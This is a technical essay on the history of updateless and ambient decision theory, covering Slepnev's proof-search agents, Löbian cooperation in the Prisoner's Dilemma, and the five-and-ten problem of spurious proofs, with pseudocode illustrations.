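In a May 2010 exchange under *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, Nesov at first mistook Wei Dai's theory for substitution, although he already used the term "ambient control" by then. This suggests that the history is more complicated than the group first using substitution and then abandoning it.

Nesov based his reading on the symbol S, which appears in Wei Dai's world programs wherever they call the agent. He took S to be a parameter. A function of S contains no information about what S is, so an agent that receives the world in this form can't recognise another instance of its own code. AlephNeil's diagrams can be read similarly, because the person who draws them decides which of the predictor's branches depend on the player's strategy.

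After Wei Dai's correction, Nesov described updateless decision theory as "secretly ambient control, expressed a notch less formally". He had first taken it for a theory of worlds parametrised by the agent's code, and he called that theory "explicit updateless control".

Wei Dai's founding post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, supports this correction. It lets an agent ignore a program when working out the consequences of a choice if the program never calls the agent with the input in question and is logically independent of the agent's output. A theory of substitution would only need to check for calls. The second condition covers what Wei Dai called logical consequences, and agent2() is linked to the agent in this way. In September 2010 Nesov himself credited Wei Dai with the first scheme in which an agent infers such dependencies automatically.

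So Wei Dai had no theory of pure substitution to abandon. The means of inference changed in 2010, when formal logic replaced the unspecified mathematical intuition module. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *ambient decision theory* has at different times called it "a further development" and "a variant" of updateless decision theory. "Variant" seems the better word, since the two theories have the same aim. People still used substitution as a shortcut for simple examples, and some readers continued to defend it as the better approach.

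The May exchange also showed that both theories assume the agent knows its own source code. Wei Dai's agent knows its code by quining, a programming technique that lets a program contain a description of its own text. One participant asked how such an agent could verify that the description is correct. If someone replaced the description with another program's code and left the rest of the agent unchanged, the agent would have to notice the swap, which seemed impossible without an outside device to read its real code.

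The difficulty is greater for people, since nobody has a copy of their own code. One participant suggested letting "I choose A" stand for the choice of everyone with the same experiences and memories. Another objected that two people could share all their memories, yet one could have a hidden mechanism that made that person defect. Ambient control therefore starts with an agent that already has a correct definition of itself.

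### Why not just replace the call, or assume the right function?

Drahflow defended plain substitution in a comment under Nesov's post and received world2() in reply. Drahflow had a point about Slepnev's original world(), where both methods lead to taking one box. The reply shows only that substitution fails when the world depends on the agent's decision without visibly calling the agent.

Drahflow also thought that an agent that knows its world program is just a less general version of one that receives the program as an argument. Nesov agreed in a sense, but added that an agent could know facts about the world program that it couldn't derive from the program's text, or couldn't derive in time. The equality of agent() and agent2() might be such a fact.

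After the October post, another reader proposed that the agent treat the world as a function of a variable ranging over possible agents, find the best agent, and do whatever that agent would do. This would let the agent prove facts about its own decision without contradictions, and the proofs would include the principle of maximising utility. But in Newcomb's problem, someone would still have to decide whether agent2() varies along with the agent. If it stays fixed, the best agent takes both boxes.

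The most persistent objector proposed in 2011 to forbid hidden references to the agent's choice. Under this proposal, a decision theory receives the source code of a world program and returns a strategy, which the world program then takes as its argument. The objector compared this to a challenge and a response. The author writes the world program before the strategy exists, so the program can't contain a hidden copy of the strategy. An author who wants copies has to include the rules for making them.

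The objector's change has the advantage of matching how people usually state decision problems and keeping the question separate from the method of answering it. The objector also described it as a mere rearrangement, under which results in one system carry over to the other. It rules out some awkward problems, such as the world that pays a dollar only if the agent's source code is a prime number. Nesov didn't think that case needed ruling out, because the agent receives the same amount whatever it does, and a decision theory can correctly conclude that the choice makes no difference.

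Nesov replied to the argument from timing that one can copy an agent without knowing its strategy. The agent's code exists before anyone runs it on a particular world, so an author can hide a copy of it in that world. The world will then depend on whatever strategy the agent arrives at when facing it.

Nesov replied more generally that the objector had assumed the solution. He granted that an agent given a function from actions to outcomes, guaranteed to be the right one, only has to maximise it. But world3() is also such a function, and it is the wrong one. Believing that a right function exists doesn't help the agent find it. Updateless decision theory was meant to produce that function, so people who start with the function will see no need for the theory.

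Nesov and the objector disagreed less about the answer than about whether the problem's author or the agent should supply it. In Newcomb's problem, the objector's corrected world program would give 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for two, the same utility function Nesov wanted the agent to derive. For a textbook problem, where the author knows every dependence, the objector's rule is simpler and loses nothing. But Nesov said that we don't get to choose the real world. He had in mind an agent in a world that nobody wrote as a problem, where it may not be feasible to discover that some convoluted process depends on the agent's action.

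This argument also raises a problem for Nesov's own view, because an agent that can't recognise a disguised copy of itself doesn't benefit from a theory that requires it to take the copy into account. *Controlling Constant Programs* requires the agent to search for these connections but doesn't specify how. In world2() the agent reaches the right answer because it knows that agent2() agrees with it. If it had only the two pieces of code, it would first have to prove that the two agree, and no method can do that for every pair of programs.

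The October version didn't fill the gap. Nesov noted that the agent has to stop reasoning at some point, perhaps after a certain number of proof steps, when time runs out, or when it proves a statement that counts as sufficient. He didn't choose among these, and he listed the lack of a formal account as an open problem. The stopping rule can change the decision, because an agent that stops before it has connected agent2() to itself doesn't know what its action implies about the second box. Will_Sawin, who otherwise admired the September post, said the most pressing question was how to handle worlds too complicated for the agent to prove the necessary statements in reasonable time. He suggested some system of uncertain proofs, an idea close to Wei Dai's earlier mathematical intuition module.

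The same gap appears in functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky later developed with Nate Soares. It too asks the agent to suppose that a fixed computation has a different output. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review, observes that the theory's proponents don't explain how to calculate the probabilities of outcomes under such a supposition, and that they acknowledge this as the main open question. Nesov credited Slepnev with the first explicit algorithm for the narrower case in which the agent can prove what it needs. That algorithm had found the necessary moral arguments in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

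## Proof search: look for theorems linking each action to an outcome

Slepnev's algorithm in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* searches by brute force. The agent generates every text up to a fixed length, checks which of these texts are valid proofs in a system such as PA, and keeps the theorems of the form "agent()==a implies world()==u". When the search ends, it returns the action that came with the highest u. In outline:

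```
def agent():
    best_action = default
    best_utility = None
    for text in all_texts_up_to(max_length):
        if text is a valid proof of "agent()==a implies world()==u"
           for some a in actions and some number u:
            if best_utility is None or u > best_utility:
                best_action = a
                best_utility = u
    return best_action
```

The search always ends, because there are finitely many texts up to the limit and checking each one takes finite time. Two copies of the agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma inside world() don't call each other forever, as one reader worried they would, because neither copy runs world(). The search ignores theorems about any number that isn't on the list of actions, because the agent can easily prove that it never returns such a number and could therefore prove any payoff for returning it.

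### Newcomb's problem, with and without a separate predictor

Both theorems about Slepnev's world() have short proofs. Each assumes a value for agent() and traces it through the code of world(), without using the code of agent(). The agent finds that taking one box yields 1,000,000 and taking two yields 1,000, so it returns 1.

In world2(), where the predictor agent2() has different code, the proof needs one more line at the start:

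1. agent2()==agent().
2. Suppose that agent()==1.
3. Then agent2()==1, from lines 1 and 2.
4. The second box therefore holds 1,000,000.
5. The last line adds nothing, because agent() doesn't return 2.
6. So agent()==1 implies world2()==1000000.

If line 2 is instead agent()==2, the second box is empty and the result is 1,000. The agent again takes one box and gets the million. Substitution could not use the lemma in line 1, because an agent that only replaces calls never compares one program with another.

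Nesov had stipulated that the two programs agree, but Slepnev's agent has to prove this from their code, within its limit on proof length. Slepnev called that "a very strong condition" but thought that programs could satisfy it. For example, if agent2() is the agent's own code with every name changed, a proof can go through the two programs side by side. The proof's length then depends on the length of the code and hardly at all on the running time. *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* (2012) later gave this task to a separate module called the Correlator, which looks for structural similarities that prove two programs equal. A second module, the Simulator, tries to find a program's value by running it for a limited number of steps.

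### Why the agent receives the payoff it proved

Slepnev called the reason his algorithm works "very weird" and advised people to read the explanation more than once. At least one of the two implications the agent compares has a false antecedent, so it is not obvious why comparing them should lead to a good action.

The action the agent takes is the easier case. Suppose it returns a because, of the theorems it found, "agent()==a implies world()==u" has the highest u.

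1. PA is sound, so this implication is true.
2. The agent returns a, so the first half of the implication is true.
3. Therefore world() returns u.

The agent can't be disappointed, in the sense of choosing an action for a payoff that it then fails to receive.

The other danger is that the agent might prove too much. If it proved that it won't take some action b, every claim about the payoff of b would follow, and the numbers would mean nothing. Slepnev's argument is that such a proof would undo itself:

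1. Suppose the agent finds a proof that it won't return b, with some room left before the length limit.
2. A few more lines turn this into a proof that agent()==b implies world()==u, where u can be any number that fits, such as one more than the best figure for the other actions.
3. The search covers these slightly longer proofs too, so b now has the highest number and the agent returns b.
4. PA has then proved something false, which a sound theory never does.

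If the agent had refuted every action on its list, it would still have to return one of them, with the same result. So a sound theory gives the agent no such refutation, except perhaps one so close to the limit that the extra lines don't fit.

For the same reason, and with the same exception for proofs close to the limit, the agent can't prove two different payoffs for one action, since together they would imply that it doesn't take that action. One reader used this to complete the argument for Newcomb's problem. The agent proves a payoff of 1,000,000 for taking one box and 1,000 for taking two, and it can't prove any other payoffs, so it returns 1.

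PA can prove that agent() returns 1 by tracing the agent's run step by step, but the run includes checking every text up to the limit, so this proof is far longer than the limit. The argument above rules out any proof short enough for the agent to find.

Slepnev wrote that most of the agent's theorems rest on false premises. The commenter torekp objected that the agent uses no false premises. It proves statements that begin with "if", and these are true whether or not the agent does what follows the "if". This description is better, and it removes some of the strangeness because the agent never believes that it takes both boxes.

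### What the argument leaves open

The argument secures the payoff of the chosen action, and it guarantees that the agent hasn't turned down a higher number that it proved for another action. It says much less about whether those other numbers are right. One reader imagined that the search finds these two theorems:

- agent()==1 implies world()==5
- agent()==2 implies world()==1000

The agent then returns 2 and receives 1,000, as the argument implies. But the argument doesn't show that the agent would have received 5 if it had returned 1. Soundness doesn't guarantee this either, because an implication whose first half is false is true whatever number it contains. If the search also finds a theorem that derives the payoff for returning 1 from the code of world(), the two figures have to agree, since otherwise the theorems would together prove that the agent doesn't return 1. If the search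 finds no such theorem, the 5 goes unchecked, and a misleading proof about an action the agent doesn't take could in principle keep it from choosing a better one. The reader didn't expect this to matter in practice, except in worlds so complicated that the proofs become too long.

Slepnev also pointed out a limit of the result. His agent can reason about its own possible actions, but he warned that it would "fail miserably" if it reasoned about another agent in the same way. Suppose the agent tries to work out what would follow if some simple program B returned 2, when B in fact returns 1. It can run B, prove that B doesn't return 2, and then derive anything from the supposition that it does. The agent would respond to a proof that it won't take some action by taking that action, but B doesn't respond to such proofs.

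### Why the agent can't use the argument itself

A reader asked why the agent couldn't follow the same argument. The agent has proved that taking one box yields 1,000,000 and taking two yields 1,000, and it knows that its code picks the action with the higher payoff. Couldn't it conclude that it won't return 2, and then derive a contradiction?

The reader later worked out the answer. To conclude that it will return 1, the agent would have to show that the rest of the search contains no proof of a higher number for 2. The argument above does so by assuming that PA is sound, or at least consistent. PA can't prove its own consistency, so the agent can prove only "if PA is consistent, then agent()==1". No PA proof within the limit rules out the search finding a proof that taking both boxes yields a billion.

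A commenter on *Controlling Constant Programs* stated the same point as a rule: if the agent proves that it takes some action, with enough room left to extend the proof, it doesn't take that action. A proof of agent()==1 also refutes agent()==2, so the agent can extend it to prove that agent()==2 implies an enormous payoff.

Another reader tried to give the agent the missing knowledge by adding the axiom that if one action provably leads to more than another, the agent doesn't take the other. The axiom only describes how the agent works, but in Newcomb's problem it lets the agent rule out both of its actions. The agent first proves that it doesn't return 2. Then "agent()==2 implies world()==1000000000" is true simply because its first half is false. A billion is more than a million, so by the same axiom the agent doesn't return 1. The reply was that the rule for turning theorems into actions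 has to stay outside the theory in which the agent proves them. A programmer can use the rule to check that the agent does well, but the agent can't use it to work out what its actions lead to.

### Two programs that prove they agree

Slepnev came to this agent from an earlier result about cooperation. *AI cooperation in practice* (2010) opens with a puzzle about a program, A, that has access to its own source code. A checks all proofs up to some enormous length. If it finds a proof that A returns 1, it returns 1, and otherwise it returns 0. Both answers look possible, since A would return 1 only because it had found a proof that it does. Slepnev's answer was that A returns 1, for the same reason that PA proves a sentence amounting to "this sentence is provable".

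The second puzzle is a Prisoner's Dilemma between programs A and B, each of which can read the other's code. Each searches for a proof that the two return the same value, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. The strategy was Yudkowsky's, and informally it amounts to "I cooperate if and only if I expect you to cooperate if and only if I cooperate". Slepnev claimed that both programs cooperate, even if they use different proof systems and different length limits.

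Let E be the statement that A and B return the same value, and call a statement provable if both programs' searches would find a proof of it. The proof then adapts the usual proof of Löb's theorem:

1. If E is provable, then E is true. The code of A and B shows this, because both searches would succeed and both programs would cooperate.
2. Gödel's method of constructing sentences that refer to themselves gives a sentence K that amounts to "if K is provable, then E".
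3. Suppose that K is provable. Then "if K is provable, then E" is provable, since K amounts to exactly that.
4. On the same supposition, "K is provable" is itself provable, because a machine can check the proof of K, and a record of the check is a proof that K has one.
5. From lines 3 and 4, if K is provable, then E is provable.
6. From lines 5 and 1, if K is provable, then E is true.
7. Line 6 is what K amounts to, so lines 1 to 6 prove K. K is therefore provable.
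8. From lines 6 and 7, E is true.

Both programs can carry out this reasoning, so both searches find a proof of E and both programs cooperate.

Each use of "provable" here means provable within some length limit, and the limits differ because a record of checking a proof is longer than the proof. Slepnev, under his forum name Cousin it, wrote out the details on the LessWrong wiki in *AI cooperation in practice*. The proof there takes twelve steps and uses six increasing limits, all below the maximum length of the search. The limit inside K needs the most care, because it has to be large enough to cover the proof of K, and that proof mentions the limit. Wei Dai asked whether this might push the limit above the maximum. Slepnev had only a rough answer, which was that the length of the proof depends on how many symbols it takes to write the limits down, and a few symbols can describe an enormous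 number. He had studied the subject for four days when he posted the puzzles, and he presented the proof as tentative. Readers who went through it found no error that he had to concede.

*Loebian cooperation version 2* (2012) recalls a simpler, already known way for programs to cooperate, in which a program cooperates if and only if the other program's source code is identical to its own. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting something else. But the method fails if one player renames a variable. Slepnev's programs only need to prove that their outputs agree, so people who have never met could write them.

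The program also protects itself against an opponent that always defects. If it found a proof that the two outputs were equal, it would cooperate and the outputs would differ, so it finds no proof and defects. Both programs have then defected, which makes their outputs equal. A program that cooperated whenever the outputs *were* equal would have no consistent output here, but Slepnev's program cooperates only if it finds a proof. It can't prove equality by reproducing this short argument that it defects, as one reader thought it should, because the argument assumes that the program's own proof system is reliable, which the program can't prove.

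Against an opponent that always cooperates, the program cooperates and gets 5 with the payoffs used earlier, although it would get 6 by defecting. If it can prove that the two outputs are equal, it cooperates, which makes them equal, so by Löb's theorem it finds the proof. The program never compares payoffs. It only searches for a proof of one statement, which its programmer chose and linked to cooperation in the code.

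Two copies of the August agent, which does compare payoffs, can cooperate in the same way if world() calls the same agent() for both players, because cooperating then provably yields 5 and defecting provably yields 1. A reader tried to extend this to two payoff-maximising agents with different code. Suppose there is a short proof that one cooperates if and only if the other does. Each agent can then prove that cooperating yields 5 and defecting yields 1, so both cooperate, which makes the equivalence true. By Löb's theorem, it then seems to follow that the equivalence is provable and that both agents cooperate.

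Slepnev found the gap at the step "so each cooperates". An outsider who trusts PA can draw that conclusion, but the argument needs a proof within PA, which would have to show that the agent finds no higher number for defecting. Slepnev's earlier programs cooperate as soon as a certain proof exists, which PA can verify by exhibiting the proof. A maximising agent cooperates only if certain other proofs don't exist, and PA can't establish that without a search as long as the agent's own.

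Nesov suggested an agent that cooperates if it finds any pair of proofs showing that cooperating yields more than defecting. Slepnev agreed that this would probably work. But he didn't count it as maximising utility, because the programmer has again singled out cooperation in advance, and he saw no way to extend the approach to games in general.

### From an action to a policy

The agent described so far receives no observations. Giving agent() an input and letting it search for the best response would bring back the flaw in Wei Dai's first version. Nesov suggested leaving agent() without inputs and having it return a policy instead. A comment below *Controlling Constant Programs* describes this as "unconditionally making a single conditional choice".

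Counterfactual mugging shows how it works. Let agent() return a table with an entry for the situation in which Omega asks for the money:

```
def world():
    tails = -100 if agent()["asked"] == "pay" else 0
    heads = 10000 if agent()["asked"] == "pay" else 0
    return 0.5 * tails + 0.5 * heads
```

The first call to agent() is the player's response after the coin lands tails, and the second is Omega's prediction after it lands heads. The program computes the payoff for both sides of the coin and returns the average. The agent can prove that the table with "pay" implies world()==4950 and that the table with "refuse" implies world()==0, so it returns the first table. When Omega later asks for 100 dollars, the player looks up the entry and pays. None of the theorems assumes that the coin has landed tails, so the agent never discards the heads case.

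As McAllister noted of Wei Dai's corrected theory, an algorithm that remembers its best policy never needs to calculate expected utility again.

In the copying game, the search finds one theorem for each of the four policies. Two of the policies give 10 dollars, and the agent above keeps whichever it finds first, so search order breaks the tie, as alphabetical order did before.

The correctness argument also works for policies instead of actions, provided the policies are finite tables. If agent() could return any program as its policy, two programs with different code might respond identically to every observation, and the agent would have to prove separate theorems about each.

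### Proofs in place of mathematical intuition

Proof search replaces the mathematical intuition module and uses theorems instead of probabilities. If the agent cannot prove what an action leads to, it has no utility value for that action.

Proof search can still handle ordinary chance, because the world program can average over it. If a random fault makes the predictor wrong one time in ten, the agent can prove that taking one box is worth 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 and that taking both is worth 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 101,000. But *Towards a New Decision Theory* also relied on the module to handle links between programs that an agent suspects but can't prove, and Slepnev's algorithm has no way to handle those.

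In exchange, proof search excludes a kind of error that Wei Dai's description allowed. One reader had hoped to judge a candidate module by how much probability it gave to false statements, and then found a counterexample:

```
def world():
    return 1000 if agent() == 1 else 5
```

Suppose the module gives 99 percent probability to "agent()==1 implies world()==1" and to "agent()==2 implies world()==5". An agent that relies on it returns 2 and gets 5, which is 995 less than it would have got by returning 1. Yet both statements are true, the first because the agent didn't return 1, so the module's probabilities were almost exactly right. Slepnev concluded that such a module could be completely truthful and still "evil", and that the difference between truth and provability might be central to decision theory. His own agent reads the code, proves that agent()==1 implies world()==1000, and returns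 1. He also doubted that anyone could repair the module, since proving that it works would take assumptions about its good behaviour that human mathematical intuition doesn't satisfy.

### What the search costs, and what happens when it finds nothing

Slepnev noted that a programmer could write his agent in any ordinary language. Running it is another matter. He guessed that the proof of cooperation between two programs would have a length of about 10,000, which means trying some 2^10,000 candidates, a number with more than 3,000 digits. A reader estimated what limits are feasible:

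| Computer | Longest proofs it could search |
|---|---|
| A home computer | about 50 |
| A worldwide network of computers | about 100 |
| A computer the size of the universe, at the physical limit of speed | about 500 |

These are rough guesses, but no plausible correction would close the gap. Another reader doubted that the August agent could finish even Newcomb's problem.

Shortcuts help only partly. A program could try promising proofs first and fall back on the full search if they fail. Its opponent would then only need to verify that the shortcut leads either to cooperation or to the full search. The reader who made the estimates objected that the extra code would probably lengthen the proof about the program, and that no real computer could finish the full search anyway. Slepnev added that against an opponent that always defects, the program has to run the search to the end. He accepted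 that his agent was "completely impractical" and suggested that a more realistic one might check proofs from elsewhere, such as those in books on game theory, instead of finding its own.

The agent may also finish its search without finding a theorem of the right form. In world2(), suppose it can neither prove that agent2() agrees with it nor work out what agent2() returns. It can still prove that taking one box yields either 0 or 1,000,000, and that taking both yields either 1,000 or 1,001,000. But the algorithm accepts only theorems that give a single number, so the agent returns its default. If that default is zero and agent2() also returns zero, the agent receives the million by luck, because the code penalises only the answer 2.

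If the agent finds a theorem for only one action, it takes that action, however low the utility, because it has no other utility to compare.

One commenter proposed filling such gaps with assumptions. The agent would prove statements of the form "X and agent()==a together imply world()==u", where X is an unproved claim, and average the payoffs for each action, giving more weight to shorter claims. Slepnev pointed out that X could be the statement "false", which is short and implies any payoff. Another reader suggested logics in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. A third wanted to take the assumptions from the world program itself. If world() calls a function fact() that returns 0 or 1, the agent can prove what each action yields in both cases and weight the payoffs by the probability of each case. That avoids the problem with "false", but the agent again needs a source of probabilities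 for facts it can't compute, which Wei Dai's module was meant to supply.

The programmer also has to choose the length limit. Too low a limit excludes theorems the agent needs, and the world program doesn't show how high the limit must be. Slepnev called the limit a "magic constant" in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (December 2011) and looked for a way to do without it.

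## How a valid proof can lead the agent to the worse action

When the search finds nothing, the agent falls back on its default. It can also find a theorem that is valid and misleading, and a very simple world program is enough to show how:

```
def world():
    if agent() == 1:
        return 5
    else:
        return 10
```

The agent should return 2. If it returns 1 instead, agent()==2 is false, so "agent()==2 implies world()==0" is true, even though no line of the program returns 0. An agent that had proved both this implication and "agent()==1 implies world()==5" would compare 0 with 5 and return 1, which would make the first implication true.

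A proof of this kind is called spurious. It validly shows that an action leads to a bad outcome, but the implication holds only because the agent doesn't take that action. PA has therefore proved nothing false. The agent gets 5 when it could have had 10, and it sees no sign of a mistake because it receives exactly the payoff it proved for action 1.

Later writers call this the five-and-ten problem and state it as a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. Informally, an agent that knows it always takes the larger sum might reason that if it took the five, the five would be the larger sum, so the other bill must be worth less. A program that accepts only valid proofs might reason this way, although a person choosing between the bills would not.

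### Warnings before there was an example

In the August 2010 discussion of *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, a reader warned that Slepnev's argument leaves the payoffs of untaken actions unchecked, but gave no example. The reader thought that a claim about what world() would have returned after another action had no clear meaning beyond the fact that the search had found a certain theorem. The reader also doubted that anyone could write a simple world program on which the algorithm fails.

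Nesov explained elsewhere in that discussion that an agent able to figure out what it will decide can also produce spurious arguments for any decision. He therefore wanted the agent not to know its decision while it looks for consequences. He didn't think this would handicap the agent much, because the decision depends on what it finds.

In December 2011, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* described how an agent that searches for proofs without a length limit could go wrong. The agent might find a "silly" implication and stop before it reached the "serious" one, and its decision would then make the silly one true. A commenter applied this to Newcomb's problem, where the agent finds a proof that it takes both boxes, deduces that taking one box implies a payoff of 0, and takes both boxes. Nobody had yet published a program that provably does this.

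### The March 2012 construction

Fallenstein was the first to argue that spurious proofs were a problem for updateless decision theory, and Nesov and another LessWrong member, orthonormal, asked for a formal version. Slepnev, posting as cousin_it, supplied one in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). His agent receives a proof P from outside instead of searching for one, checks it, and acts on it if it validly shows that some action is best.

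If world() simply called agent(P), the proof P would have to contain statements about agent(P), and therefore contain itself with room to spare. No text is long enough for that. Slepnev instead had the programs refer to a short function that generates the proof, here called finder():

```
def world():
    if agent(finder()) == 1:
        return 5
    else:
        return 10

def agent(P):
    if P is a valid proof of
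       "agent(finder())==a implies world()==u, and
        agent(finder())!=a implies world()<=u"
       for some action a and number u:
        return a
    else:
        do whatever
```

A suitable proof must show that action a yields u and that no other action yields more. Without such a proof, the agent uses its own methods, whatever they are.

The finder() that Slepnev chose goes through all possible proofs and looks for a proof of a single sentence, X:

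agent(finder())==1 implies world()==5, and agent(finder())!=1 implies world()<=5.

The part before "and" follows from the code of world(). The part after it is the misleading one, since every other action yields 10. X and finder() refer to each other, which quining makes possible. To see that X has a proof:

1. Suppose that X is provable. Then finder() eventually reaches a proof of X and returns it.
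2. The agent checks the proof, finds it valid, and returns 1.
3. world() therefore returns 5, which makes the part of X before "and" true.
4. Since agent(finder())!=1 is false, the part after "and" is true as well.
5. So if X is provable, X is true. Lines 1 to 4 only trace what the programs do, and PA can carry them out. PA therefore proves "if X is provable, then X".
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

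finder() finds the proof, and the agent returns 1 and receives 5.

X is true, because the agent does return 1, and a commenter who briefly thought the proof system proves falsehoods withdrew the objection. For this world program, X is equivalent to "agent(finder())==1". If the agent returns 1, both parts of X are true. If it returns anything else, world() returns 10 and the part after "and" is false. So finder() is in effect searching for a proof that the agent will return 1, and the agent returns 1 when it receives one. X follows the same pattern as the sentence H, which PA proves although nothing supports H except its own provability.

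The same method could have led the agent to the better action. If finder() looked for a proof that action 2 yields 10 and nothing else yields more, it would also succeed, and the agent would return 2. Whoever writes finder() therefore determines which action the agent takes. Slepnev concluded that valid arguments can make such an agent choose arbitrary actions, so guaranteeing that a proof searcher or a mathematical intuition module returns only valid arguments isn't enough.

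Nesov traced the danger to two features. First, finder() ignores natural proofs and accepts only the spurious one, a selectiveness he called "motivated skepticism". Second, the agent acts on whatever finder() returns, which guarantees that even such a selective search succeeds instead of running forever.

As written, finder() needs exponential time. Slepnev had tried and failed to write a version that would assemble the proof directly from the steps of Löb's theorem, and he asked his readers for one. A commenter, gRR, outlined a proof that would contain an argument that X is true if finder() returns a valid proof of X, an argument that finder() does return one, and then X itself.

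### The same failure by accident

This can happen even if nobody writes a malicious finder(). Slepnev suggested adding a long and complicated computation to the "else" branch of world(), before it returns 10. The natural proof that action 2 is best has to work through this computation, so it becomes much longer. The spurious proof for action 1 doesn't use the "else" branch, so its length hardly changes. A module that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs, to save computation, may return the spurious proof.

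If the long computation returns 0 instead of 10, action 1 is the best action, and the agent may still choose it because of the spurious proof. A programmer who tested the agent only on this version would see nothing wrong.

orthonormal asked whether the failure extends to an agent that lists proofs by length and acts on the first one that shows some action to be best. Could someone write a world program for which a particular spurious proof comes first? Slepnev didn't know. gRR tried to write one by having world() search for proofs itself and set the payoffs according to what it found.

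These attempts ran into a difficulty that the March construction avoids by having finder() look for only one sentence, so that any proof of X is certain to reach the agent. An agent that takes the first suitable proof may find a different one earlier, so "if X is provable, then X" no longer follows from reading the code. One of gRR's programs got around this, but it gave 5 for action 1 and 0 for everything else regardless of the agent, so action 1 was the right choice. In another, world() also assumed that PA is consistent, and Slepnev questioned one of the early steps of the proof. The discussion did not settle orthonormal's question.

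*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of their environment, is more definite. It first describes an agent that takes the 10 dollars by default and switches to the 5 only if it proves that the 5 leads to more. By Löb's theorem, this agent always takes the 5 if it searches long enough. The survey describes this example as lopsided, because only a proof in favour of the 5 can change the agent's action. If the agent instead accepts a proof in favour of either bill and tries short proofs first, it takes the 10, because the natural proofs are very short.

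The survey then claims that an equivalent but less predictable universe reverses the result, because the shortest proof will bypass the complicated part and be spurious. It doesn't derive this. To do so, it would have to show that the agent finds no other suitable proof first, which is the step where gRR failed.

### Which searches are exposed

The August 2010 agent searches every proof up to a length limit and takes the action with the highest utility it found. In the five-and-ten problem, a short proof from the code shows that taking action 2 implies a utility of 10. If the search also found a proof that taking action 2 implies a utility of 0, the decision wouldn't change, because the agent keeps the higher number. The two theorems together would also prove that the agent doesn't take action 2, and Slepnev's argument rules out such a proof, except perhaps close to the length limit.

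The search also cannot find a payoff above 10 for action 1, because the agent always receives the payoff it proved for the action it takes. So the exhaustive agent takes the 10 dollars.

This depends on the theorem about the 10 dollars fitting within the limit. If the computation in the "else" branch is long and the limit is low, the agent may prove only that action 1 yields 5 dollars. It then takes the 5 and loses 5 dollars because it lacks the theorem about the 10. A spurious theorem that action 2 yields 0 could survive in this case, since no theorem about the true payoff contradicts it, but it wouldn't make the result any worse because the agent already ignores actions for which it has proved no payoff.

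A spurious theorem can lead the agent to the worse action when finding it ends the search. An agent with no limit on proof length needs some other stopping rule, and a natural one is to stop once it has proved one utility for each action. It then never finds the theorem that would have contradicted the spurious one. In 2010 Nesov conjectured that an agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against a near-copy could safely stop at the first proof that ranked the two actions and take whichever ranked higher. Slepnev found this "very hard to believe".

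Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, worked out exactly when an agent fails if it stops at the first utility for each action. The agent can ask an oracle whether PA proves a given statement, so the length of proofs doesn't matter. For each action it has a list of possible utilities. It asks about them in order, stores the first one that PA proves, and finally takes the action with the highest stored utility. Say that its list begins with 5 for action 1 and with 0 for action 2:

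1. PA proves that agent()==1 implies world()==5, so the agent stores 5 for action 1.
2. Suppose PA proves agent()!=2. Then it also proves that agent()==2 implies world()==0.
3. The agent asks about 0 first, so it stores 0 for action 2.
4. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent returns 1, and agent()!=2 is true.
5. PA can follow lines 1 to 4, so it proves "if agent()!=2 is provable, then agent()!=2".
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves agent()!=2.

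The agent therefore stores 0 for action 2 and takes the 5 dollars. Line 3 works only because PA can prove in which order the agent asks its questions. The existence of a proof for 0 doesn't by itself imply that the agent finds it before the proof for 10. If it did, the same argument with the two actions swapped would prove that the agent returns 2, and PA would be inconsistent.

Benson-Tilsen proved that for each action such an agent stores either the true utility or the first utility on its list. If PA proves a false utility for an action as well as the true one, it refutes the action, and every utility follows, including the one at the top of the list. The agent's choice therefore depends only on the true utilities, the first entries and the rule for breaking ties. For the five-and-ten problem, this gives:

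| First entry for action 1 | First entry for action 2 | The agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 or 10, depending on how it breaks ties |
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

When both lists begin with 0, PA can't rule out that the agent stores 0 for both actions, and the tie-breaking rule then decides the outcome. If ties go to action 1, the Löbian argument above still refutes action 2, and the agent receives 5. If ties go to action 2, the same argument refutes action 1, and the agent receives 10. When the lists begin with 0 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, the agent chooses correctly but underrates action 1, because a spurious theorem assigns that action 0.

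A list guarantees the best action, whatever the true utilities are, only if it begins with the best possible outcome for every action. Benson-Tilsen compared this arrangement to the chicken rule, a repair from 2011.

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) uses an algorithm with this order built in. It goes through the outcomes from best to worst, checks whether some action provably leads to each one, and returns the first such action it finds. In the five-and-ten problem it starts with 10, and PA proves that action 2 leads to 10. If PA had refuted action 1, it would also prove that action 1 leads to 10. The algorithm could then return action 1 only if PA had proved a falsehood. Otherwise it returns action 2, so the spurious theorem does no harm.

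This protection applies only when an agent reasons about itself. Soares and Fallenstein gave the example of a program that always returns Low, in a world where High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that this program doesn't return Med, so it also proves that returning Med implies an outcome of 3. If the algorithm checks Med before High, it outputs Med as the program's best action. Slepnev's 2010 agent had the same weakness when it reasoned about other programs.

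### Could the agent screen out spurious proofs?

Slepnev admitted in December 2011 that nobody could say exactly how a silly implication differs from a serious one. One reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* proposed calling an implication silly if the easiest way to prove it is to refute its first half or to prove its second half outright. People on the private list had already considered this. Slepnev replied that he could set Löbian traps for any such criterion by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

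There are also misleading implications that PA can prove without refuting the action. *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, a later post, uses these programs:

```
def world():
    if agent() == 1:
        if PA is consistent:
            return 10
        else:
            return 0
    else:
        return 5

def agent():
    if PA proves "agent()==1 implies world()==10":
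        return 1
    else:
        return 2
```

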